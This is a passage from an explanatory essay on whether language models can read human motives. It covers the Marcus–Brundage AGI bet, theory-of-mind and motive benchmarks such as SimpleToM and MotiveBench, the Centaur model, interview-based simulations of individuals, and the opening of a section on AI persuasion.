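2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the *New York Times*, without obvious fabrications.
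4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
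9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI systems can do at least eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if they can't. Judges whom both men accept will decide. The tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems, but developers may adapt a system to a task with a reasonable amount of work and money. The two men suggest a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The system may not read reviews of the films and novels first, which rules out one of the shortcuts to predicting the detective's announcement.

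Marcus and Brundage agree that passing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They don't say this about predicting motives alone, and their terms don't imply it, because a system could fail both the film and novel tasks and still pass the other eight. A system that passed both would still need to pass six more. They also sort the tasks by difficulty: four that one might expect of ordinary adults, two that need experts, and four at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The film and novel tasks evidently belong to the first group.

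Sutskever, Yudkowsky and Branwen do not make the stronger claim either in the arguments described here. Sutskever takes predicting the culprit in a mystery novel as a sign that a system has understood something important about the novel. Branwen lists the schemers at dinner as one example alongside melting ice cream and logic.

The bet is still open. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted this as correct and added "or maybe any". Jessica Taylor, who grades predictions about AI every year, agreed that he was right in *2025 in AI predictions*, but thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. By September 2026, Marcus (2026) still put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

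Marcus has a stake in that count, and the judges haven't ruled. He also published it just before GPT-6 Astra came out, and Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth task. The film and novel tasks are open to dispute because a system might explain the characters' motives in nineteen novels but invent a scene in the twentieth, and the judges would have to decide whether that was reliable.

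A win for Marcus wouldn't show much about generality. Scott Alexander, in a blog post reproduced on the wiki page *Miles Brundage*, agreed with critics who thought Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. He worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery but not quite write a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory. Hardly any human could do eight of the ten tasks. Doing eight would be impressive evidence of generality, but a system could do far fewer and still be as general as the people judging it.

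Early forecasts suggest that people didn't expect AI to learn to read motives at the same time as it gained other abilities. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. A related question on the same page asked whether AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and the forecast was 99%. The deadlines are two years apart, which explains some of the difference. Still, most of these forecasters seem to have regarded the novel as one of the easier tasks, and few would have thought that passing it meant AI could do the rest.

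### Whether a narrow system could pass

Other abilities that seemed to require general intelligence have turned out not to, and predicting human motives could easily be another. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Sutskever for Clearer Thinking, remarked that people have often said a computer that could do some particular task could do anything a human can, but then a computer has done the task and not much else. Sutskever agreed, and said that because people find certain tasks hard, they can't imagine a computer solving them without solving everything else.

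A narrow system can predict some behaviour that comes from motives. For example, an insurer's program might learn from old records which claims tend to be false, and flag those that involve stolen jewellery, new policies or round numbers. It may catch most of the people who lie because they are in debt, but nothing in it represents debt or the wish to escape it. It would therefore have no basis for predicting whether the same people would still lie if the money went straight to their landlords.

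Naming motives is harder than flagging claims, but a system might still learn it as a narrow skill. Mainstream films use a fairly short list of motives, such as love, money, revenge and the fear of being found out, and filmmakers want audiences to be able to follow them. A system that picked the best match from the list would often be right. Restricting Marcus and Brundage's first two tasks to mainstream works makes them easier to judge, but also easier to pass by this kind of matching.

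Premise 4 is supposed to exclude such systems by requiring new situations. For that to work, the answer should depend on a fact that the story supplies and that changes what the characters have reason to do, like the invented custom in Marta's town. The insurer's program and the system with the short list would both fail on such questions.

Language models write code, translate and give everyday advice, so few people would call them narrow in the way that Deep Blue was. It is less clear whether their abilities hold up in unfamiliar conditions. A high score on familiar stories, such as GPT-4o's on the Strange Stories test, is little evidence that they do.

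### General minds that read people badly

Failing the test would be weaker evidence about generality than passing it. Some people can prove theorems, run a farm and learn languages but are regularly baffled by what their colleagues want, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. An alien physicist might be cleverer than any human and have no idea why anyone would lie about paint, because its planet had never had anything like a brother. If it learned quickly once it arrived, that would be a better sign of its generality than its first answers.

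At most, the premises support the inference from reading motives well in new situations to having wide abilities. The reverse doesn't follow, because a system with wide abilities could still read motives badly if it knew too little about human beings. Such ignorance could explain the alien's failures, but it is a less plausible explanation for a language model's, since the model has trained on an enormous number of stories, letters and arguments. If it fails to use this material in a slightly unusual case, that is at least some evidence that it has trouble applying what it knows.

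### Choosing motives

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that choosing motives sets people apart. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes a post in which he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not mechanically turning motivations into actions or prompts into output. He compares this to science, which in his view starts when somebody sees a problem and doesn't extract theories from data. He says we know that people are general intelligences from their stories, meaning the history of what they decided mattered and what they did about it.

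On this view, even a perfect score on a test of predicting other people's motives would not show human-level understanding, because Yudkowsky's actress could predict what everyone in town wanted without ever taking up a project of her own.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the answer. Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. The physics would surely be the most persuasive part, though. A model that has read a thousand scientists' memoirs could produce a moving account of why it chose quantum gravity, whether or not the account was true, so the account alone has the same weakness as other fluent explanations.

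Much of the disagreement is about what "general" means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's well-known 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. The source of the goals doesn't matter under this definition, so a system that pursued only other people's goals could be just as general as one that set its own. Someone who relies on a system to do a job may well prefer that it have no goals of its own.

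Deutsch has noticed that people differ in their ability to decide what is worth doing, which tests of motive-reading don't measure. A scientist who always picks trivial or hopeless problems will achieve little, however well she works on them. Judges could test this ability in a machine by letting it choose its own problems and waiting to see whether it chose well, though this would take far longer than asking it about a film.

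The two abilities also overlap. If Ivan asks Marta outright whether she likes the green, she has to decide whether she cares more about his feelings or about being honest. To decide well, she needs to imagine how he would react to the truth, and how he would feel if he found out later that she had lied twice.

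## How well models read motives in stories and test questions

To imagine how Ivan would react to white walls, Marta has to remember that he knows nothing about the decorator. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether children can keep track of what other people know, and researchers now give the same tests to language models. Most of this work is about beliefs. Tests of motives came later, and it is harder to say which answers to them are right.

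### A bag with the wrong label

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside it and reads the label. The model had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. That is the correct answer because Sam knows only what the label says.

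Like the marble test, this one tests understanding of a belief, not a motive. Kosinski also used a second ending, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and the model has to fill in what Sam loves eating. GPT-3.5 again rated chocolate most likely, at 82%. This ending involves a desire, but Sam's delight is already part of the story, which includes only two foods.

Each of the 40 tasks included a false-belief story, three versions in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly. A model that got 98% of prompts right, with its mistakes falling at random, would solve only about 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72). According to *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the journal version of the paper, two OpenAI models from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20% of the tasks.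 GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

Kosinski thought that, given these results, psychologists had to either accept that the models have a theory of mind or rethink the tests. He considered the tests valid and concluded that the models have a theory of mind.

### Small changes to the story

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) replied to an early version of Kosinski's paper, which had reported that the best model performed at the level of nine-year-olds. Ullman changed the story so that Sam should no longer expect chocolate, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would.

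| Change to the story | Probability that Sam believes "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box. Kosinski had asked where John would look for the cat. When Ullman asked where Mark thought it was, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

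With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 predicted in the first ending that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate, but in the second that she was delighted because she loved popcorn. Ullman had at first reported chocolate for both. He later traced the chocolate answer in the second ending to an extra space he had typed before "Sam finds the bag".

He argued that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplying, because the failure suggests it never learned the method. He also rejected Kosinski's choice, arguing that a test can be valid for children but not for a machine, since we are entitled to consider how the machine probably produces its answers. Maudlin makes the same point in his argument about apples and imitation fruit.

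But a failure can have several causes. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. (Ben Bergen also worked on the Turing test experiments.) Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container can recognise what is in it. A model with this gap lacks some common sense about eyesight, but it could still have some idea that people have beliefs. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's paper, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend the approach of animal researchers, who rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one by one and build a case from many kinds of evidence.

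Strachan and colleagues compared two families of models with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at detecting a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it, while Meta's LLaMA2 beat people at this. Follow-up tests indicated that both faux pas results were misleading. LLaMA2 seems to have tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, which is the right answer in a faux pas story. GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

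Models also do unusually well on questions about false beliefs. *ToMBench* (2024) found that GPT-4 scored higher than people on these questions but about 11 points lower across a wider range of abilities (75.3% against 86.1%). Keller and Eisenmann warn that GPT-4's training data probably included many of the published test items.

### Newer models on newly written items

Ullman's stories are online too, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave the new stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reason before answering. Claude got full marks on 10 of the 14 and the others on 8. When the researchers switched off Claude's reasoning, it got full marks on only 4.

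In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked only "Why?", it changed its answer, pointing out that Jake had just put the toys there. Claude could evidently solve the problem but didn't reliably do so on the first attempt. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning improves this kind of reliability more than it adds a new ability.

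Nearly every model still failed on two kinds of altered story. In one, the object is in a see-through container, and in the other it is on top of the container, so anyone who enters the room can see it. GPT-5 got half marks on the see-through items, and every other score on both kinds was zero. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The expected answer, the suitcase, is a little less obvious than the answers to the other stories, since someone might walk to where he left a thing before noticing it elsewhere. But Claude didn't make that argument and instead reasoned as if Adu couldn't see the flower.

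De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the room. That doesn't easily explain why the reasoning models did much better on the stories about a single transparent container. In his original version of that story, Ullman states that you can see what is inside, but in his story about the cat in a glass chest, he leaves the reader to infer this. If the new items follow his wording, GPT-5 and Claude still have some of the trouble that Pi and colleagues found in 2024. There are only two items of each kind, so this evidence is weak.

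The models did better on the Strange Stories, which are closer to a test of motives because they ask why a character said something. All of them, with or without reasoning, got full marks on the stories about lies, white lies, jokes, pretence and misunderstandings. On this evidence, current models no longer have difficulty explaining an ordinary white lie like Marta's.

### What a character knows and what she will do

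Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test from 1,147 two-sentence stories of this kind, and later extended it to models as recent as GPT-5. Each story comes with three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
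3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "notices" and "thinks", which would give the answer away. They cover ten kinds of situation in which one person lacks information, including second-hand sales, medical products and locked phones. Earlier language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human checkers accepted.

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

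| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

All six models nearly always answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mould. Many then predicted that she would report it. Llama scored 10% on the third question, far worse than guessing, so uncertainty alone can't explain the result. It regularly blamed people for ignoring facts that it had just classed as unknown to them. The last three models in the table reason before they answer, and this helped, though GPT-5 did worse on the second and third questions than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

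The word "reasonable" may have confused the models, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea whether or not you know about the mould. But Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three of the models, and none ever scored above 30%. The form of the stories may also mislead a system that learned from fiction. One story opens with a rare, venomous snake in a toolbox, which leads readers to expect that the snake will matter. Emily carries the toolbox past her neighbour, and GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. But people know how stories work too, and the human volunteers who answered questions on 50 of the stories were much more consistent across the three questions than the models were.

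Gu and colleagues then tested whether extra instructions would help. One was a general request to think step by step, and another reminded the model of its own answer about what the character knew. A more specific one told it to think carefully about what each person was or wasn't aware of. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for predicting the action and the second is for judging it.

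| Help given | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% / 15.3% | 67.0% / 24.9% |
| Think step by step | 62.8% / 39.2% | 77.2% / 39.4% |
| Reminder of its earlier answer | 82.8% / 42.2% | 96.9% / 84.1% |
| Think about what each person is aware of | 87.4% / 86.7% | 92.7% / 77.8% |
| Reminder and awareness instruction | 93.5% / 94.7% | 96.9% / 96.5% |

With both kinds of help, the models did almost as well at predicting and judging as at identifying what the character knew. They had the information and could use it, but without help they often failed to identify it as relevant. General advice wasn't enough, because GPT-4o could reason step by step about the danger of snakebite without addressing whether the neighbour knew of the snake.

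Much of what a test of motives should measure is whether the model recognises what is relevant, and an instruction to consider what each person is aware of tells the model what is relevant. The score also depends on what the examiner asks. On the same stories, GPT-5 would score 98.5% if asked what people know and 64.4% if asked what they will do. If a user told it about the decorator and then asked what Ivan would do on Thursday, it might answer that he would hurry home to save his green walls, although nobody has told him they are in danger. Mancoridis and colleagues found a similar gap between defining a concept and applying it.

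A model may also do badly when asked about a character's belief but well when it has to produce that belief as part of a plan. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give other characters particular true or false beliefs without any persuasive talk. GPT-5 completed about 80% of these tasks, more than the human participants did, though changes of context affected it more. For some models, failing a question about a character's beliefs predicted failing the matching task, but for GPT-5 it didn't, so a score on one kind of task can be a poor guide to the other.

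### Inferring what someone likes

Mary's motive is always clear, because she wants crisps she can eat. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, varied what the character wanted as well as what he believed. In their test, Jason stands beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and his beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He may like both fruits or only one. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and preferences.

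Among the rules the researchers compared, GPT-4o's predictions best matched one that weighs Jason's beliefs, his likes and the effort of walking as a sensible person would. The nearby box is the right answer 85% of the time, which makes this match less impressive, but GPT-4o's predictions still fitted this rule better than one that always chooses the box.

Muchovej and colleagues then set the same problem at a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each may be action, romance or both, and the character can't ask anyone which is which. Every case with fruit has an exact counterpart with films, so a system with one general picture of how beliefs and desires produce actions should give matching answers in both settings.

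They measured the match with a correlation, which is 1 if answers in one setting perfectly predict those in the other and 0 if they don't predict them at all. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.78 for inferring what the character believed, 0.48 for predicting his action, and only 0.18 for inferring what he liked.

Suppose Jason thinks the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, and he walks to the basket. He presumably likes oranges and dislikes apples, or he wouldn't have made the walk. If someone thinks the early film is action and the late one is romance, and he waits for the late one, his choice is the same kind of evidence about his taste in films. GPT-4o's conclusions in the first kind of case barely predicted its conclusions in the second.

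The answers needn't be identical, because waiting an hour and a half is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. But if the wait only made every conclusion about his tastes somewhat firmer, the correlation would stay high. A better reason for caution is that Muchovej and colleagues didn't use people as their standard, so their study doesn't show how consistent people would be. They also tested only one model, from May 2024, which didn't reason before answering. That model did best at carrying over beliefs and worst at carrying over desires, so its success with beliefs was a poor guide to its success with motives.

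### MotiveBench

Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025) devoted all of *MOTIVEBENCH* to motives. They wrote 200 scenarios, each about a person with a job or background, and three questions per scenario. The first gives the person's behaviour and asks for the motive. The second gives the motive and asks what the person will do. The third gives neither and asks for the most likely pair of motive and behaviour. Every question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%.

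Half the scenarios were based on invented characters, a quarter on Amazon reviews and a quarter on blog posts. Yong and colleagues sorted the motives by Abraham Maslow's five levels of need: physical needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation (the wish to fulfil one's potential). Within these levels they used a finer list of 16 desires, such as curiosity, status and vengeance.

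Of the 29 models tested, GPT-4o did best, with about 81%. The strongest open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-32B, scored about 78%, GPT-3.5 scored 51%, and some small models scored not far above chance. GPT-4o scored 86% on physical needs but 77% on love and belonging, and ten leading models averaged 79% and 68% on those two levels. Marta's wish to spare her brother falls under love and belonging, the level on which models scored lowest.

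Telling the models to think step by step lowered most scores. GPT-4o dropped from 81% to 76%, although the same instruction had helped it predict actions in SimpleToM. Yong and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning leads models to pick the most logical motive, while people go by what fits the situation. All these models are old and lack the later training in reasoning that made such a difference to Claude's results on the altered false-belief stories.

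If reading motives draws on many other abilities, models that do it well should also do well at other things. Yong and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those on LiveBench, which tests six general abilities, including mathematics, coding and language. The average correlation was about 0.82. They took this as a sign that motives are a separate dimension, but a correlation that high fits the idea that reading motives goes with general ability. The support is only modest, because large models beat small ones at almost everything, so many narrow tests would produce a similar figure.

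### Who decides the right answer

In one MotiveBench item, Emily Carter, an astrophysicist, has to give a speech at a demanding conference. She spends her evenings preparing and seems unusually tense. The correct answer is that she worries her talk won't meet the audience's standards. One of the wrong answers is that she wants to impress her colleagues. Her tension does suggest worry, but she may well be worried because she wants to impress them, so both answers can be true, as with Marta's reasons for choosing Thursday.

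Another item is about Samantha, a country singer who visits barbecue restaurants in Texas to learn about local traditions. The question is what she will do next and why. In the answer key, she writes a ballad about it to deepen her ties with the community. GPT-4o chose a fund-raising concert, which Yong and colleagues called too idealistic. The ballad may be the better guess, but Samantha is fictional, so we can't check either answer against what she did. We can only find out which option most people prefer.

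Language models drafted the questions, and the researchers spent about six minutes revising each one. Five annotators from a group of 15 then answered each question. At least three of the five agreed on 98% of the questions, and the annotators' answers matched the researchers' answer key 93% of the time. The researchers then corrected the questions on which people disagreed. GPT-4o's score of 81% is therefore how often it chose the consensus answer. People didn't always choose that answer either, so the gap between GPT-4o and a typical person is probably smaller than the 19 points between GPT-4o and a perfect score.

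GPT-4o's score of 81% depends on the mix of questions, so it doesn't show how often the model would be right about motives in ordinary life. Yong and colleagues had strong models attempt the draft questions, sorted the questions by difficulty, and chose a balanced mix. Every score would have been higher with more easy questions. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also helped write the questions and then took the test, which may have given them some advantage.

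An answer key can be wrong when a story allows two good readings. In one of the Strange Stories that de Haan and colleagues used, a boy cleaning a kitchen opens a cabinet, and a pack of flour falls out and bursts. His father comments on how clean everything is. The correct answer, according to the key, is that the father is being sarcastic. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess yet, and they lost a mark. In another story, a clever child playing hide-and-seek hides in the shed, which is the obvious place. The keyed answer is that this is a double bluff. Several models answered that the child chose the shed because it was the best place to hide, which could also be true.

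Another problem is that models may have seen the test material in training. Yong and colleagues wrote new questions to avoid this, but half their scenarios were based on Amazon reviews and blog posts that were already public. GPT-4o scored 92% on the Amazon scenarios and 77% on each of the other two kinds. It may have seen the reviews in training, or it may be easier to say why someone bought a monitor bracket than why someone wrote a diary entry. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. Gu and colleagues' stories have also been public, but that would tend to raise a later model's score, so it can't explain why GPT-5 did so badly at predicting what people would do.

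### Longer stories

A MotiveBench scenario is usually a paragraph long, whereas the film and novel tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet require a system to follow how characters' motives change over a whole work. Contamination is harder to rule out with a novel, because a model trained on *Wuthering Heights* and its study guides can explain Heathcliff's revenge without using the copy it is given.

An examiner could first ask the model the questions without giving it the book, then discount any it answers correctly from memory. She could use a novel published after the model's training ended and, as the bet requires, withhold the reviews from the model. Or she could remove a character's reason for jealousy from the text and check whether the model's explanation changes.

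None of these checks controls for what a model has learned about fiction in general. Novelists usually mention the facts that explain what a character does. If a widow in a crime novel has just changed her will, readers know that the will matters. Real people's lives contain far more facts, most of them irrelevant to what they do next, and nobody has marked the important ones. A model that reads a new novel well has learned to use an author's clues, as a good human reader does, but it could still misread people's motives when nobody has selected the clues.

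High scores on these tests show that a model can often predict what most readers would say about a character's motives. This ability is useful to an editor or a teacher, and it requires some knowledge of how people think about one another. But with a real person, all five annotators could agree on a motive and be wrong. If Marta had lied because she was afraid Ivan would ask her to repay money he had lent her, most readers of her story would still say she wanted to spare his feelings.

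## How well models predict and influence real people

If Marta were real, there would be a fact about whether she lied out of kindness or because of the loan, but asking her might not settle it. She might say she was being kind because she was ashamed of the debt, or she might sincerely believe it, since people can be mistaken about their own motives. So researchers mostly test models on things they can check, such as people's choices, their survey answers, and how much they give to charity. As with the farmer's sale of his field, predicting these correctly is only indirect evidence that a model understands a person's motives.

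A model can also predict a group's average accurately but predict individuals poorly. Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they would pretend to like an unwanted gift, and 70 say yes. A forecaster who guesses "yes" for everyone is right about 70 people without knowing anything about them as individuals. A second forecaster assigns 70 yeses and 30 noes at random. She matches the average exactly but would be right about only 58 people on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

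We should therefore compare predictions about individuals with a simple guess and with how often people give the same answer when asked again. Predictions can be right more often than people repeat their answers. If Marta gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time, but someone who always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

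### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes Centaur, a language model designed to predict people's choices. The researchers gathered 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote them all out as text. They then froze the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained extra weights equal to 0.15% of the original number. They calculated the training loss only on the tokens that recorded a person's choice.

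In one of the experiments, participants choose between spaceships that fly to different planets in search of treasure. Centaur receives the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next choice. This lets it adjust its predictions to an individual, although its only information about her is her earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and models that psychologists built for particular kinds of task. The figures are average penalties of −log P, so lower is better.

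| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's penalty of 0.44 means it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. It beat those models in all but one experiment.

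The other three rows cover new tasks, some of which differed more from the training data than others. The training data had no gambling games with exactly three options, but it did have games with two and with more than three. Logical reasoning was a new subject, and Centaur improved on Llama there. But the questions were based on the American law school admission test, which usually gives five options. If they kept all five, giving each option an equal chance would have a penalty of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's.

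Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. In one gambling game, it scored about as well as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. In the spaceship task, it reproduced the range of human strategies, not just the average one. This is better evidence than predicting a person's next choice, because the model can't succeed merely by continuing the pattern in that person's earlier choices.

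Liu and Ding (2025) asked how much Centaur depends on knowing what the task is. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, they took the four tasks it predicted best and tried three changes:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time.
- They deleted everything except the choices themselves.

Centaur did worse after each change, so it had been using the original text. But it still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice.

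The order to choose J is the least convincing of these tests. Centaur is meant to predict what the participants did, and the record shows that they did not follow the order, so a good predictor should ignore it. The last test is much more damaging, because a string of key presses contains no information about trees, planets or rewards. A model that predicts well from it can't be working out what the person was trying to achieve.

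Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. According to a *Science* news story (O'Grady, 2025), they complain that it can recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. People have to remember the digits with limited memory, whereas Centaur has the whole list in its input. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a version that behaved like a person in such tests wouldn't explain why people behave that way. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur reads a written version of each experiment, while the people may have seen pictures or had to respond under time pressure.

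Centaur's developers are not known to have replied publicly to Liu and Ding. Live Science asked them about the findings but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Their original paper already partly addresses the complaint about explanation. It presents Centaur as a tool for building theories and includes a case study in which they used its predictions to improve a simpler model that people can read. The improved model suggested that people combine several rules of thumb when they choose. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extends this approach by using Centaur's simulated participants to develop theories, then checking those theories against ten experiments with real people.

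That is a good use for a predictor, and it doesn't require the predictor to think as people do. But Centaur offers only limited evidence about whether models can read motives. In many of these experiments the participants are trying to earn points, so their motive is known from the start and the model only has to predict how they go about it.

### Simulating particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They have since revised the paper using a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later.

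The researchers gave Claude information about one participant at a time and told it to answer as that person would. From that information, they removed the questions being tested and others that overlapped substantially with them. The survey column below shows how often the prediction matched the person's answer on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The games column shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

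| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Error in economic games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The baseline makes the same prediction for everyone, using the most common answer in the survey and the average choice in the games. Knowing a person's age, sex, race and similar details improved accuracy on the survey by about one percentage point. With the interview and the other survey answers, Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, a real gain in knowledge of individuals.

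*Identity from the Outside* (2026) urges care in reading this project's older, widely repeated result that simulated people were 85% accurate. That figure was the simulation's accuracy divided by people's accuracy at repeating their own answers. By that measure, the best simulation in the table scores 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. The paper also points out that matching recorded answers captures only a narrow part of a person. A match doesn't show that a simulation could pass for that person in conversation, least of all with people who know them well.

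Claude got some answers right by finding them in the interviews and others by inference. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the tested questions and gave a basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Making that inference requires knowing how people live, but not what they want.

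The economic games come closer to testing motives, because a player has to decide how much she cares about her own earnings, about fairness and about other people. Even with two hours of interview to draw on, Claude did no better in these games than predicting the average choice. People's choices were consistent enough that better predictions were possible. Claude's simulated players also stayed too close to whatever would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and the values they express, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

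A simulation that lacks personal detail can easily give the false impression that it captures a particular person. Peng and colleagues had criticised simulated individuals on this point, and Park and colleagues repeated their test, comparing each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. The simulation based on details such as age and sex agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey added, it agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time.

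Even the better simulations exaggerated the group-level effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 4.9, though they were good at predicting which effects would be larger. That success may not carry over to other experiments, because only five were tested.

Researchers who need only the average don't need interviews. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses no individual records to predict how groups of people will answer surveys. Its measure of error is roughly the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to be correct. On questions held back from surveys of a familiar kind, the error was 4.5%, against 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographic facts and 5.6% for the national figure.

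The national figure was already close, and the AI model improved on it by about one answer in a hundred. On entirely new questions, two general-purpose Claude models did better than the specialised one, with errors of 3.7% and 3.3% compared with 4.7%. These results don't test knowledge of individuals, so there is no retest to compare them with. A group's average can stay the same while many of its members change their minds, if the changes cancel out.

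### Persuading people

Influencing people seems to require more than predicting them, since a persuader has to find something that will sway a particular person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Their preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, appeared in June and was later revised.

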